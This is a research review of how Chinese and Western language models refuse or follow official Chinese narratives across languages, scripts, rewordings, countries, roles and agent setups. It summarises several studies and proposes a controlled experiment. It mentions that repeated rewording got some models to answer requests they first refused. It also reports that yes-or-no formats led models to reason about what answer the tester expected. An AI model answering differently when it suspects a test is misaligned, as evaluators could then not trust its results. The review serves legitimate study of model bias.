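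The 30 fresh questions on each topic give a fairer English figure because Naseh and colleagues didn't filter them by R1's response. R1 withheld at least 95% of those answers overall. These questions differ from the translated ones, but the two figures suggest that R1 withheld answers at nearly the same high rate in English and Chinese.

Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the much lower rates in Korean and Farsi. R1 answered about 1,900 prompts in Korean and 3,900 in Farsi for which it had withheld answers in English. Some translations may have softened the question, especially since most of the prompts came from informal posts on Reddit and Twitter. Translating the prompts into Chinese by the same method made almost no difference, but GPT-4o may translate less faithfully into Farsi. SpeechMap also found that Qwen3 was less consistent in Finnish, which suggests that the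 constraint is weaker outside Chinese and English.

Naseh and colleagues' selection also excluded questions where R1 answered in English but would have withheld the answer in Chinese. The collection can therefore reveal only the opposite flips, where R1 was freer in Chinese than in English, and there were only about 43 of those. The flip rate between English and Chinese could be well above the 0.43% that the table seems to imply.

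R1 refused about 270 of the prompts in English, but in Chinese it refused about two and gave the official line on nearly all the rest. This change from refusal to steering counts as a flip under the definition of consistency used here, but it barely affects the total share of withheld answers.

### Chatbots that answered alike in every language

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, found that the chatbots of DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba responded to questions in English, French and Japanese almost the same way as to questions in Mandarin: they refused, or gave answers in line with the official narrative. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers gave the chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics in 2025, with the accounts' location set to New York and their language to Simplified Chinese.

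None of the chatbots gave any information about Liu Xiaobo's life. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole reply vanished as soon as "Liu" appeared. On other topics, the chatbots gave long answers. Qwen dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation", and Baidu's Ernie described investigations of the camps as rumours spread by hostile forces.

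Reporters Without Borders doesn't give separate rates for each language or say how often it repeated the questions. "Almost identical" is its overall judgement, which could miss a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that asking in English didn't reliably get around the constraint, but weak evidence that language had no effect.

A benchmark on Taiwan gave a similar result. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5 each scored 1 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. The paper concludes that the censorship applies regardless of language. But the equal scores don't show that each model responded to every question the same way in both languages. If each point stands for one question, a model could have passed one question in Chinese and a different one in English, so that two of its ten results differed. Several Western models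 scored lower in Chinese than in English. Phi-4 also did worse in Chinese in Frank's test, though in a different way.

CBS News reporters also ran into constraints when they questioned Qwen in English (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*). Qwen denied that there were forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China. It answered a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom Chinese dissidents have compared to Xi Jinping, with a warning to use respectful language. These are single examples without Chinese counterparts, so they show only that the constraints extend to English.

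### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the tests used different products. Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots, where a service filter can remove an answer whatever the model does. Such a filter seems to have removed the list of Nobel laureates. Ablove and colleagues, whose website tests included the same three companies, found only slightly more blocking in Chinese than in English.

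A filter like that can hide a large language gap in the model behind it. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of sensitive questions in either language, and the model refuses 10% of the remaining questions in English and 50% in Chinese. Users of the website then get no answer to 91% of sensitive questions in English and 95% in Chinese, a gap of 4 points, compared with 40 points for the model itself.

Filters can't explain all of the similarity, though, because the chatbots also gave long answers that followed the official narrative in every language. The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. Reporters Without Borders chose topics that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, and the Taiwan benchmark concerned one of the most sensitive. A model that withholds nearly every answer in English, as R1 did on the 10,030 prompts, can hardly withhold more in Chinese.

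A language gap can appear only where a model answers in at least one of the languages, and that depends on the model as well as the topic. GLM-Z1 answered provocative questions about Tiananmen in English, while R1 refused even to discuss the square's historical significance. Testing the two models with the same questions could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether language matters.

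The result also depends on what is measured, and changing the measure sometimes reverses it. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 6% of Frank's prompts in each language, so counting refusals shows no language gap. But Frank describes the model as answering factually in English, while the reviewers found propaganda in 94% of its Chinese responses. Lin's finding that Qwen2 refused less in Chinese could have the same explanation, since some of the replies that replaced refusals were propaganda.

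Within one language, changing the measure can shift a model's result by more than most of the gaps between languages. Qwen3-8B refused 12.5% of the 32 English prompts in Frank's language comparison, but elsewhere in the paper Frank says that the model censored 74% of them, a figure that presumably includes steering. If it does, Qwen3-8B doesn't belong among the models that Frank describes as factual in English but constrained in Chinese.

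The most recent figures for Qwen3.8-27B differ almost as widely. In October 2026, Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions to it in Chinese, and a language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7%) to be censored. The figure for Interpretic's modified version was 3.5%. Nous Research retrained the same model and found propaganda in 22% of the original's answers and 1% of the retrained version's, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. The 86.7% and 22% figures could both be correct, because the evaluations used different criteria. A refusal, for example, is censorship but contains no propaganda.

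Both companies stood to gain from a high figure for the original model, because each was promoting a version with the constraint removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Interpretic's page doesn't name the model that judged the answers or mention any human checks, and that no independent replication had appeared by 1 November. Interpretic also asked its political questions only in Chinese, so the 86.7% can't show whether Qwen3.8 is stricter in Chinese than in English.

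The choice of measure matters more for newer models, because many of them rarely refuse in either language. Frank marks the two Qwen3.5 models, which refused nothing, as steering in both English and Chinese. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) scored the position each answer took instead of counting refusals. Chinese models still leaned further towards the government's side in Chinese than in English.

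## Why the language of a question changes the answer

A model might answer a question differently in Chinese for at least three reasons. First, Chinese web pages repeat the government's account of events more often than English ones do, so a model may learn that account along with the language. Second, if a developer did most of the censorship training in Chinese, the constraint may carry over only partly to other languages. Third, a model may take a question in Chinese as a sign that the reader is in mainland China, and adjust its answer to suit them.

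These explanations lead to different predictions. If the training text is responsible, any model that learned from the Chinese web should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in other languages, wherever its developer is based. It should do so mainly by steering, because newspapers contain official accounts but few chatbot-style refusals. If censorship training is responsible, the gap should appear only in censored models and should include refusals. If the apparent audience is responsible, telling a model where its users are should change its answers even when the language stays the same. A single model could show all three effects.

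### Official accounts in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced official wording from Chinese newspapers into training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train models, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

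About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

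OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised official phrases. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The official text was therefore probably in their training data.

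Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra pre-training to Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on the scripted news, another on unscripted but state-controlled news on similar topics, and another on general Chinese web text. All of them then received the same English-only post-training. Each version answered 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a version trained without the extra text.

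After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer about the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 general web documents answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

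Training text can therefore make a model favour the government when it answers in Chinese, even without censorship training. The experiment can't show how large this effect is in commercial models, because Llama was trained on the official articles at the end of its pre-training, when new text tends to have the most influence. Its training data also contained little other Chinese text to balance them.

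The effect also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in Traditional Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese. This order makes more sense if the model's lean is partly tied to the written characters that the languages share. The apparent audience explains it poorly, since a question in Japanese doesn't suggest a reader in mainland China.

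### The same gap in American models

Waight and colleagues also looked for a language gap in commercial models. They put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers so both were in the same language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

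With AI judges and a larger set of questions, the figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions from real users. The models were from 2023 and 2024, but the project's website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, includes a replication with newer ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious reason to train their models to follow Chinese censorship rules, so censorship training is an unlikely cause of this gap. The gap could come from the training text or from the models adjusting to the apparent audience. Either could also explain another result from the audit, that questions in Chinese tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not about Britain or the United States. Chinese media may write more kindly about China's partners, or the models may have adjusted their answers to readers who seemed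 likely to favour those countries.

Other languages show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to answer more favourably about the government in the national language than in English. This correlation across countries is again consistent with both explanations, training text and audience.

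The share of official text varies greatly by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched a large collection of web pages for state media articles and found that they made up as much as 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. That figure covers state media from any country, not just China, but it suggests that official accounts could have more influence in languages with little other text online.

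### Simplified and Traditional characters

When a model answers differently in Chinese and English, the translation may have changed the meaning of the prompt. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, largely avoided this problem by comparing two Chinese scripts, the Simplified characters used in mainland China and the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A prompt can have the same words and grammar in both.

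The answers could still differ sharply. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their festivals and music and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described concentration camps and accused the government of genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven American models with 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns. They repeated each prompt ten times. To judge the answers, they trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from those in Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*.

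On sensitive subjects, four of the seven models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models) gave significantly more answers that resembled censored text in Simplified than in Traditional characters. Llama showed a difference for ordinary nouns too, so its result may have nothing to do with censorship. The classifier flagged many of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as resembling censored text, but almost none of their Simplified ones.

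Refusals don't support the hypothesis either. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified, although one Gemini model accounts for most of the difference. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in refusals as potential evidence of censorship bias whichever script had more, which weakens their conclusion that every model showed such bias. The classifier's results for GPT-4o and the Gemini models are better evidence, because those models showed no such difference for ordinary nouns.

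Ahmed and colleagues also asked the questions in English and told the models which script to answer in. The classifier no longer found a significant difference for Llama or the Gemini models. But on a separate measure of how opinionated the answers were, six of the seven models were still more neutral in Simplified characters, although two of those six also differed on ordinary nouns. The language of the answer therefore seems to matter as well as the language of the question. This could be because writing in Simplified characters makes the model draw more on mainland text, or because the request for Simplified characters is a clue about the audience.

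In tests for Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, Ozerov found a gap between Simplified and Traditional characters in much newer models. Free-form answers were slightly more favourable to China when the questions were in Simplified characters. The gap was much larger in multiple-choice tests.

All three explanations can account for a gap between Simplified and Traditional characters. The two scripts come with different bodies of text and suggest different readers, and a mainland developer would probably do its censorship training in Simplified. The small size of the gap in free-form answers helps distinguish the explanations, because a model that adapted strongly to its audience should answer a reader in Taiwan very differently from one in Beijing. The training-text explanation predicts a smaller gap, since Llama's lean in the pre-training experiment carried over strongly from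 Simplified to Traditional.

### Is the gap larger in Chinese models?

If training text were the only cause, Chinese and American models trained on similar text should have similar language gaps. A larger gap in Chinese models would suggest that their developers do something differently. They could be training the models to censor in Chinese, but they could also be using more Chinese text, or text they had cleaned to meet the national standard.

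Yang and colleagues' study of models that accept images, described earlier, compared seven Chinese models with Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Pixtral. Neutral prompts asked the models to describe a photograph or give information about a person or event. All nine models advanced the official narrative more often in Chinese than in English, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points.

| Models | Official narrative in English | Official narrative in Chinese | Difference | Odds ratio |
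|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese | 7.1% | 18.7% | 11.6 points | 3.0 |
| Two non-Chinese | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.8 points | 4.3 |

Which group has the larger gap depends on the measure. The share of answers advancing the official narrative rose by more percentage points in the Chinese models, but the odds of such an answer (the share that advanced the narrative divided by the share that didn't) rose by a larger factor in the other two models. If the odds had risen by that larger factor in the Chinese models, about 25% of their answers in Chinese would have advanced the narrative.

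Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models in how much language changed the odds. But the test included only two non-Chinese models, so it couldn't rule out a moderate difference. The results provide no clear evidence that censorship training widens the language gap.

The Chinese models followed the official narrative more often in both languages. The developer can matter a lot when the language is the same. In a comparison by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the prompts in Chinese.

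Yang and colleagues argue that training text is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Chinese and other models, because the difference was much larger for sensitive images (12.5 points) than for harmless ones (3.2 points). But the search of CulturaX showed that official wording is concentrated in documents about political leaders and institutions, so a model that learned from more Chinese text could differ most on sensitive subjects without any censorship training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language gap within one model isn't enough to distinguish the effects of pre-training from those of later training.

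Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones. He asked the models hundreds of questions in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese, and scored the answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). Most models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish.

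This is the best evidence that Chinese developers add to the language gap. However, American models generally scored closer to the critical end of the scale. A model that criticises the government on nearly every question in English may need a strong influence to change many of its answers, so part of the contrast could come from the scale, as in the image tests.

### Refusals point to censorship training

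Refusals are better evidence of censorship training than steering is, because ordinary web text contains few refusals. The evidence from refusals is mixed. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the models in the image tests refused slightly less often in Chinese (3.4%) than in English (4.9%).

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found that refusals and omissions were mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. The Russian models refused most often in Russian.

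A model could learn an official account from Russian state media, but it could not learn from them to apologize for being unable to answer. The developers probably restricted the models more tightly in Russian, their home language, through either training or a filter. Noels and colleagues treat error messages and identical stock replies as signs of a filter, and individually worded refusals as signs of training. In either case, the stricter treatment in Russian may be deliberate.

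Censorship in a Chinese model can extend to other languages. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 withheld almost all answers on sensitive topics in both English and Chinese, but fewer in Korean and Farsi. If the censorship comes from post-training, DeepSeek may have trained it in both English and Chinese, or trained it in one and it carried over to the other. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi suggest that it carried over only partly to those languages.

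Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was smaller in Chinese than in English, which doesn't fit any of the explanations neatly. A constraint trained mainly in Chinese should make the gap larger in Chinese, unless the models had learned in that language to refuse requests about political organising in any country.

### Telling the model where it is

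Ozerov tested the audience explanation directly by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that a model reads before the user's message. In it, he told the model that a company was using it internally and that the company was in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified location. The tests included American and Chinese models.

Stating a location in the United States generally made the answers less favourable to China. Some models gave more favourable answers when the system prompt placed them in mainland China than when it placed them in the United States. Ozerov also cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that language models form internal representations of a user's traits, such as gender and education, and that altering these representations changes the answers.

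The answers changed with the location while the language of the question stayed the same, so a bias triggered only by Chinese characters can't explain the result. This shows that some models adapt to what they are told about their setting, but not that they do the same when language is the only clue. A model might treat the name of a country as an instruction to follow local norms, or the words "mainland China" might simply lead it to draw on official text.

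A stricter test would state the same location in both languages. If a model answers differently in Chinese because it assumes the user is in China, a system prompt that places the model in the United States should shrink the gap between Chinese and English. If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be training text or censorship training. Ozerov combined the stated locations with all five question languages, which allows this comparison.

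### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies controlled the language of the censorship training. Waight and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment, but they varied the pre-training text and kept the later training the same. The missing experiment would keep the pre-training text the same and vary the language of the censorship training.

The experiment would start with a base model, one that has had no post-training. Researchers would make three copies and give them all the same ordinary instruction training in Chinese and English. They would then train one copy to withhold answers on a few political topics, using only Chinese examples. They would train the second on English translations of those examples and give the third no training to withhold answers. Finally, they would ask all three new questions on the same topics in both languages.

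The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the language gap. "Stricter" means the model withholds or steers more of its answers.

| Cause | No constraint | Constraint taught in Chinese | Constraint taught in English | Same location stated in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Stricter in Chinese | Stricter in Chinese | Stricter in Chinese | Gap remains |
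| Language of censorship training | No gap | Stricter in Chinese | Stricter in English | Gap remains |
| Apparent audience | Stricter in Chinese | Stricter in Chinese | Stricter in Chinese | Gap shrinks |

The copy that learned its constraint in English is the most useful, because it should be stricter in English only if the language of the censorship training causes the difference. Comparing the copies would also show a mixture of causes. For instance, if the copy with no constraint had a gap of 5 points and the copy taught in Chinese had a gap of 30, most of the 30-point gap would come from the constraint training.

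The researchers would need to check that both constrained copies had learned the constraint equally well, each in the language of its training examples. Otherwise, a model that was better at English could appear to have a language gap. They would also need to train each copy and ask each question several times, since both training and answers vary by chance.

A second version of the experiment could use an invented country whose politics appear nowhere on the web, so pre-training text could hardly cause a gap between the model's Chinese and English answers. Researchers could train a copy, only in Chinese, to withhold certain answers about that country, then ask it the same questions in English. Withholding the answers again would mean the constraint had followed the subject across languages, while answering freely would mean it had stayed tied to the language of the examples.

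## The same request in other words, about another country, or through a role

Testers can also keep the language the same and reword a question, make it more hostile, ask it about another country, or have the model answer in a role or a fixed format. Some of these changes alter what the user is asking, so a different answer doesn't always mean the model is inconsistent.

| What changes | Example | Is the question still the same? |
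|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Does China respect minority rights?" becomes "Are minorities' rights respected in China?" | Yes |
| Tone | "What happened in Xinjiang?" becomes "Why does China persecute the Uyghurs?" | Partly, because the hostile version adds a claim |
| Referent (the country or place) | Help with a petition in Wuhan becomes help with one in Marseille | No |
| Role or format | A free answer becomes a yes or no | Yes, but the task is different |

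A change of referent therefore tests what a constraint targets, not whether the model is consistent.

### Rewording a question

DeepSeek's R1 withheld more than 90% of its answers on 86 of Naseh and colleagues' 96 sensitive topics. The 30 questions on each topic differed in substance, so they weren't paraphrases. But if R1 were reacting only to certain phrases, it should have answered more of such a varied set. It did answer more on a few topics, including 7 of the 30 questions about the Dalai Lama.

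The style of a question may have more influence on how R1 withholds an answer. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts. R1 refused 7.8% of the mostly short, plain questions written by a language model. It refused only 1.0% of the prompts taken from Twitter and gave the official line on the rest. The two sources also covered different topics, which could explain some of the difference.

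*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording more directly. The researchers asked nine models for their positions on 24 political issues, five of them about China, and worded each question in three ways. DeepSeek's position changed with the wording on five issues, GPT-5's on one and Mistral 7B's on 11. Only one of DeepSeek's five was about China: whether the country respects the rights of minorities. The models were set to vary their output and answered each wording only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

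They also reversed the questions, for instance by asking whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified" in attacking Ukraine. A model that always agrees with the user would say yes to both. DeepSeek and GPT-4o each kept the same position on all 24 issues.

Arguments had a little more effect. DeepSeek changed its position on three issues after reading an opposing argument, and on three after reading arguments for both sides. It supported the Chinese government on Tibet and the South China Sea under every method, including translation. Its position on human rights violations in Xinjiang changed under two of the four methods. These results concern the side a model takes, so they don't show whether rewording turns a refusal into an answer.

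Liu and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing requests after they are reworded, using 144 requests for help with authoritarian projects such as manipulating an election or staging a coup. The four Chinese models eventually answered 74.5% of the English requests that they had first refused, compared with 40.7% for four American models. How often a model refused at first did not predict how often it kept refusing after rewording.

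Each refused request could get many attempts, and one success was enough, so the 74.5% doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase flips a refusal. Developers anywhere might want a model to refuse these requests, so the result is better evidence about refusals in general than about constraints on Chinese politics.

### Hostile wording

Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only accusatory or provocative prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, while Chinese models refused even when asked plainly what happened at Tiananmen Square. Frank attributes Phi-4's refusals to hostile wording and the Chinese models' refusals to the topic itself, and uses this contrast to distinguish ordinary safety training from political constraints.

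The evidence that models refuse by topic is fairly good. Frank's 32 English prompts ranged from neutral to provocative, and each had a counterpart about another country. For 29 of these pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China but not its counterpart. The three exceptions were all mild prompts, two about Covid (one neutral, one pointed) and a neutral one about censorship. Neutral prompts therefore showed this difference on six of the eight topics. But Frank combined the results of 20 models, and one Chinese model was enough for a pair to count, so this doesn't show that any single model ignores tone.

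The evidence that Phi-4 reacts to tone is weaker. In Frank's language comparison, Phi-4 refused none of the English prompts, although half were hostile, and its few refusals in Chinese came from a set with no neutral prompts.

Not all Chinese models refuse by topic, either. GLM-4, GLM-Z1 and DeepSeek-R1-7B also refused nothing in English, however hostile the prompt. To separate the effect of topic from that of tone, a tester would need to give each model neutral and hostile prompts in both languages, several times each.

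### The same request about another country

The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of what the constraints target. It covered 18 government policies, such as a minimum wage, election procedures and rules for online speech. For each policy, the researchers asked for help organising people through a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. They also asked for help with something a person could do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. Both requests came in versions that supported and opposed the policy.

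Liu and colleagues then set each version in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, which made 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 requests. Only the names of the two cities and of the government changed between settings. A request about Guangzhou and Wuhan, for example, became one about Lyon and Marseille or about the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. The similar rates for foreign and fictional places show that the models were reacting to China in particular. When asked to help organise a petition, Kimi provided a plan for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and directed the user to official channels.

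The table shows each model's refusal rates. The last column is the percentage-point increase in refusals when a request involves organising people instead of acting alone, averaged over all three settings.

| Model | Requests about China | Requests about a foreign country | Effect of organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
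| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Average of the four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27 |
| Average of four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 |

Doubao accounts for much of the average refusal rate for foreign countries. The other three Chinese models refused only 11% to 13% of those requests.

AI reviewers labelled the responses, but their mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. When people labelled a sample of 480 responses, they found refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries. The figures don't show whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a service filter, because Liu and colleagues counted a filter's block as a refusal.

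Comparisons between Chinese and American models are much less certain. Liu and colleagues tested whether the Chinese models' higher refusal rates were specific to politics, using political requests and non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but this difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment with place names avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself.

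The American models also refused more requests about China than about other places. Almost all of these refusals were of requests to organise people. Across the three settings, the models refused about 22% of requests to organise against the government and 8% of requests to organise in support of it.

One possible reason is the user's safety, since organising a protest against the Chinese government can be dangerous. This explains the Chinese models' refusals less well, because they also refused many requests to support the government or to write an opinion piece.

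### Organising people and criticising the government

Liu and colleagues based the distinction between organising and opinion on earlier research into Chinese social media. That research found that censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models' refusals follow a similar pattern:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
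|---|---|---|
| Expresses an opinion | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Helps people organise | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

High collective-action potential raised refusals by about 27 points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The models refused requests to organise in support of the government more often than requests to criticise it without organising, which is the opposite of what a constraint aimed only at dissent would produce.

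But the models also refused about 42% of requests for criticism that didn't involve organising people, against about 4% of comparable non-political tasks. Their restrictions are therefore broader than those found on social media, even though most of the models could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests.

The 42% is an average over all three settings, so the rate for criticism of the Chinese government was probably much higher. If the setting made the same difference here as it did overall, the models refused about 82% of those requests.

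Liu and colleagues included 12 non-political requests, such as help with a charity book drive, to check whether organising raises refusals even when the activity isn't political. The four Chinese models refused 3 of 24 requests to organise these activities and 1 of 24 requests for related work that a person could do alone. Organising raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points here, compared with 27 for political requests. With so few non-political requests and only four models, the difference between these two increases could be due to chance.

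Models also varied widely around this average. DeepSeek showed no organising effect, perhaps because the country alone almost determined its response. It refused 90.3% of requests about China and 11.1% of those about foreign countries. Organising affected Doubao's refusals much more, and Doubao refused many requests in every setting. Chinese models thus share a strong reaction to requests about China, but they differ in which political activities they refuse.

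### Other comparisons between countries

The country also matters when users ask questions rather than request help. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 with other models, most of them Western, on 100 sensitive questions about China and 100 about the United States. R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' on China but not on the United States.

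A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services didn't stand out on either set. This is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' conclusion that the constraint is in R1 itself. Amazon's copy may have run with different settings or instructions, or the measure may have missed some withheld answers. The score measures how far R1 is from the other models, not whether its answers are accurate, so it depends on which models are compared.

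The China Media Project found a similar pattern when it examined Qwen3's answering instructions. According to CEIAS, the model produced rules that called for "positive and constructive" answers without criticism to questions about China, but neutral and objective answers to questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. A model can invent rules when asked to describe how it works, so these rules are weaker evidence than a difference in its answers.

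### Removing the political content

If a model refuses a prompt because it is political, removing the political content should make the model more likely to answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu et al., 2025) tested this with 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets censored in five countries, not including China. The other half adapted prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects to six countries, including China, the United States and Russia.

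They used GPT-4o to extract the topics from each prompt and put them in a simple question, "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" The table shows how often five of the study's seven models refused completely.

| Model | Original prompt | Question about the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
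| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

These changes aren't flips, because the two prompts ask for different things. A model can say that it is able to discuss Tibet without giving any information about it. The shorter prompt also removes the political detail and any harmful instruction or accusation. Qwen may therefore have refused less often because of the new task, the milder tone or the missing political detail.

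Yadav and colleagues treat the remaining refusals as censorship, since a bare question about a topic can hardly be harmful. By that measure, the DeepSeek model is the most constrained of the five. It is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, so some of R1's constraint may have carried over.

But Naseh and colleagues found that the same distilled model withheld only 0.15% of answers on their 10,030 prompts. They had removed prompts that American models flagged as unsafe, while Yadav and colleagues kept such material. Many of the refusals in the table may therefore be reactions to topics that sound harmful, in China or elsewhere.

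Yadav and colleagues found that the models refused prompts about China or Russia most often and prompts about the United States or France least often, but concluded that refusals did not differ across countries overall. This doesn't contradict the large effect of place names that Liu and colleagues found. Five of the seven models in Yadav and colleagues' earlier study weren't Chinese, and a language model had written a separate prompt for each country, so the prompts could differ in more than the place name.

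### Roles

Few studies have measured how playing a role affects a Chinese model's political answers. Alali and colleagues didn't test roles, but they list them as a subject for later work. A model's answer may well depend on the role it plays, but there is no reliable estimate of how often it does.

The closest behavioural measurement comes from Yadav and colleagues, who placed their political prompts inside a hypothetical scenario. Complete refusals rose from 38.7% to 65.7% for Qwen 2.5 and from 37.4% to 62.7% for GPT-4o, barely changed for the distilled DeepSeek model, and fell from 32.5% to 21.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. A fictional setting therefore doesn't always make a model more willing to answer. The scenario also presented the models with a conflict between following the user and following their safety training, so the changes can't be attributed to the fiction alone.

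In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recorded the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in 31 languages as it answered questions normally and as it played 30 different characters. For each language, they averaged the activity in each condition and measured the difference.

The difference was largest in Chinese, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 in English. Its direction was also unusual, meaning that different features of the model's activity changed. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, Chinese scored 0.62 against English, while languages with a lot of text on the web averaged 0.85.

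Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's normal character in Chinese may involve more rule-following, perhaps because of its political constraint. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't test political questions with the model in different roles. A larger internal difference also doesn't show whether a role would make the answers more or less constrained.

### Fixed formats and agents

Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results of his political tests, sometimes substantially. In a free answer, a model can present both sides, avoid the question or refuse. Requiring a yes or no removes most of those options, so a model that would have given a mixed answer has to choose a side. That choice may reveal a position the free answer obscured, or it may be a product of the format.

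The format also led models to reason more often about which response the tester expected, which suggests that they recognised the question as a test. A model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would for an ordinary user. Political questionnaires with fixed answers are therefore a poor substitute for tests of free conversation, even though they are easier to score.

Ozerov also put his political questions to Chinese models running as agents, which use tools and work through tasks in several steps. He ran them in two programs made for coding agents, Pi and DeepSeek's own. Refusals and endorsements of official positions typically became less common, and the answers leaned less towards the Chinese government.

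The question stays the same in this comparison, so a change from refusing to answering counts as an inconsistency if it exceeds the variation between runs. The cause is less clear. The coding program's own instructions may make the conversation look like technical work. Developers may also train a model on different examples for agent work than for chat. A tester could start to separate these explanations by giving the model the program's instructions in an ordinary chat, without the tools. If the answers changed as much as they did in the full program, the instructions would be the likely cause.

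## Whether the model knows what it withholds

A model that answers a question in English but not in Chinese may be withholding the answer in Chinese, or it may have learned the fact only from English text and be unable to recall it in Chinese. In the second case, the difference comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, not from a constraint that is weaker in English.

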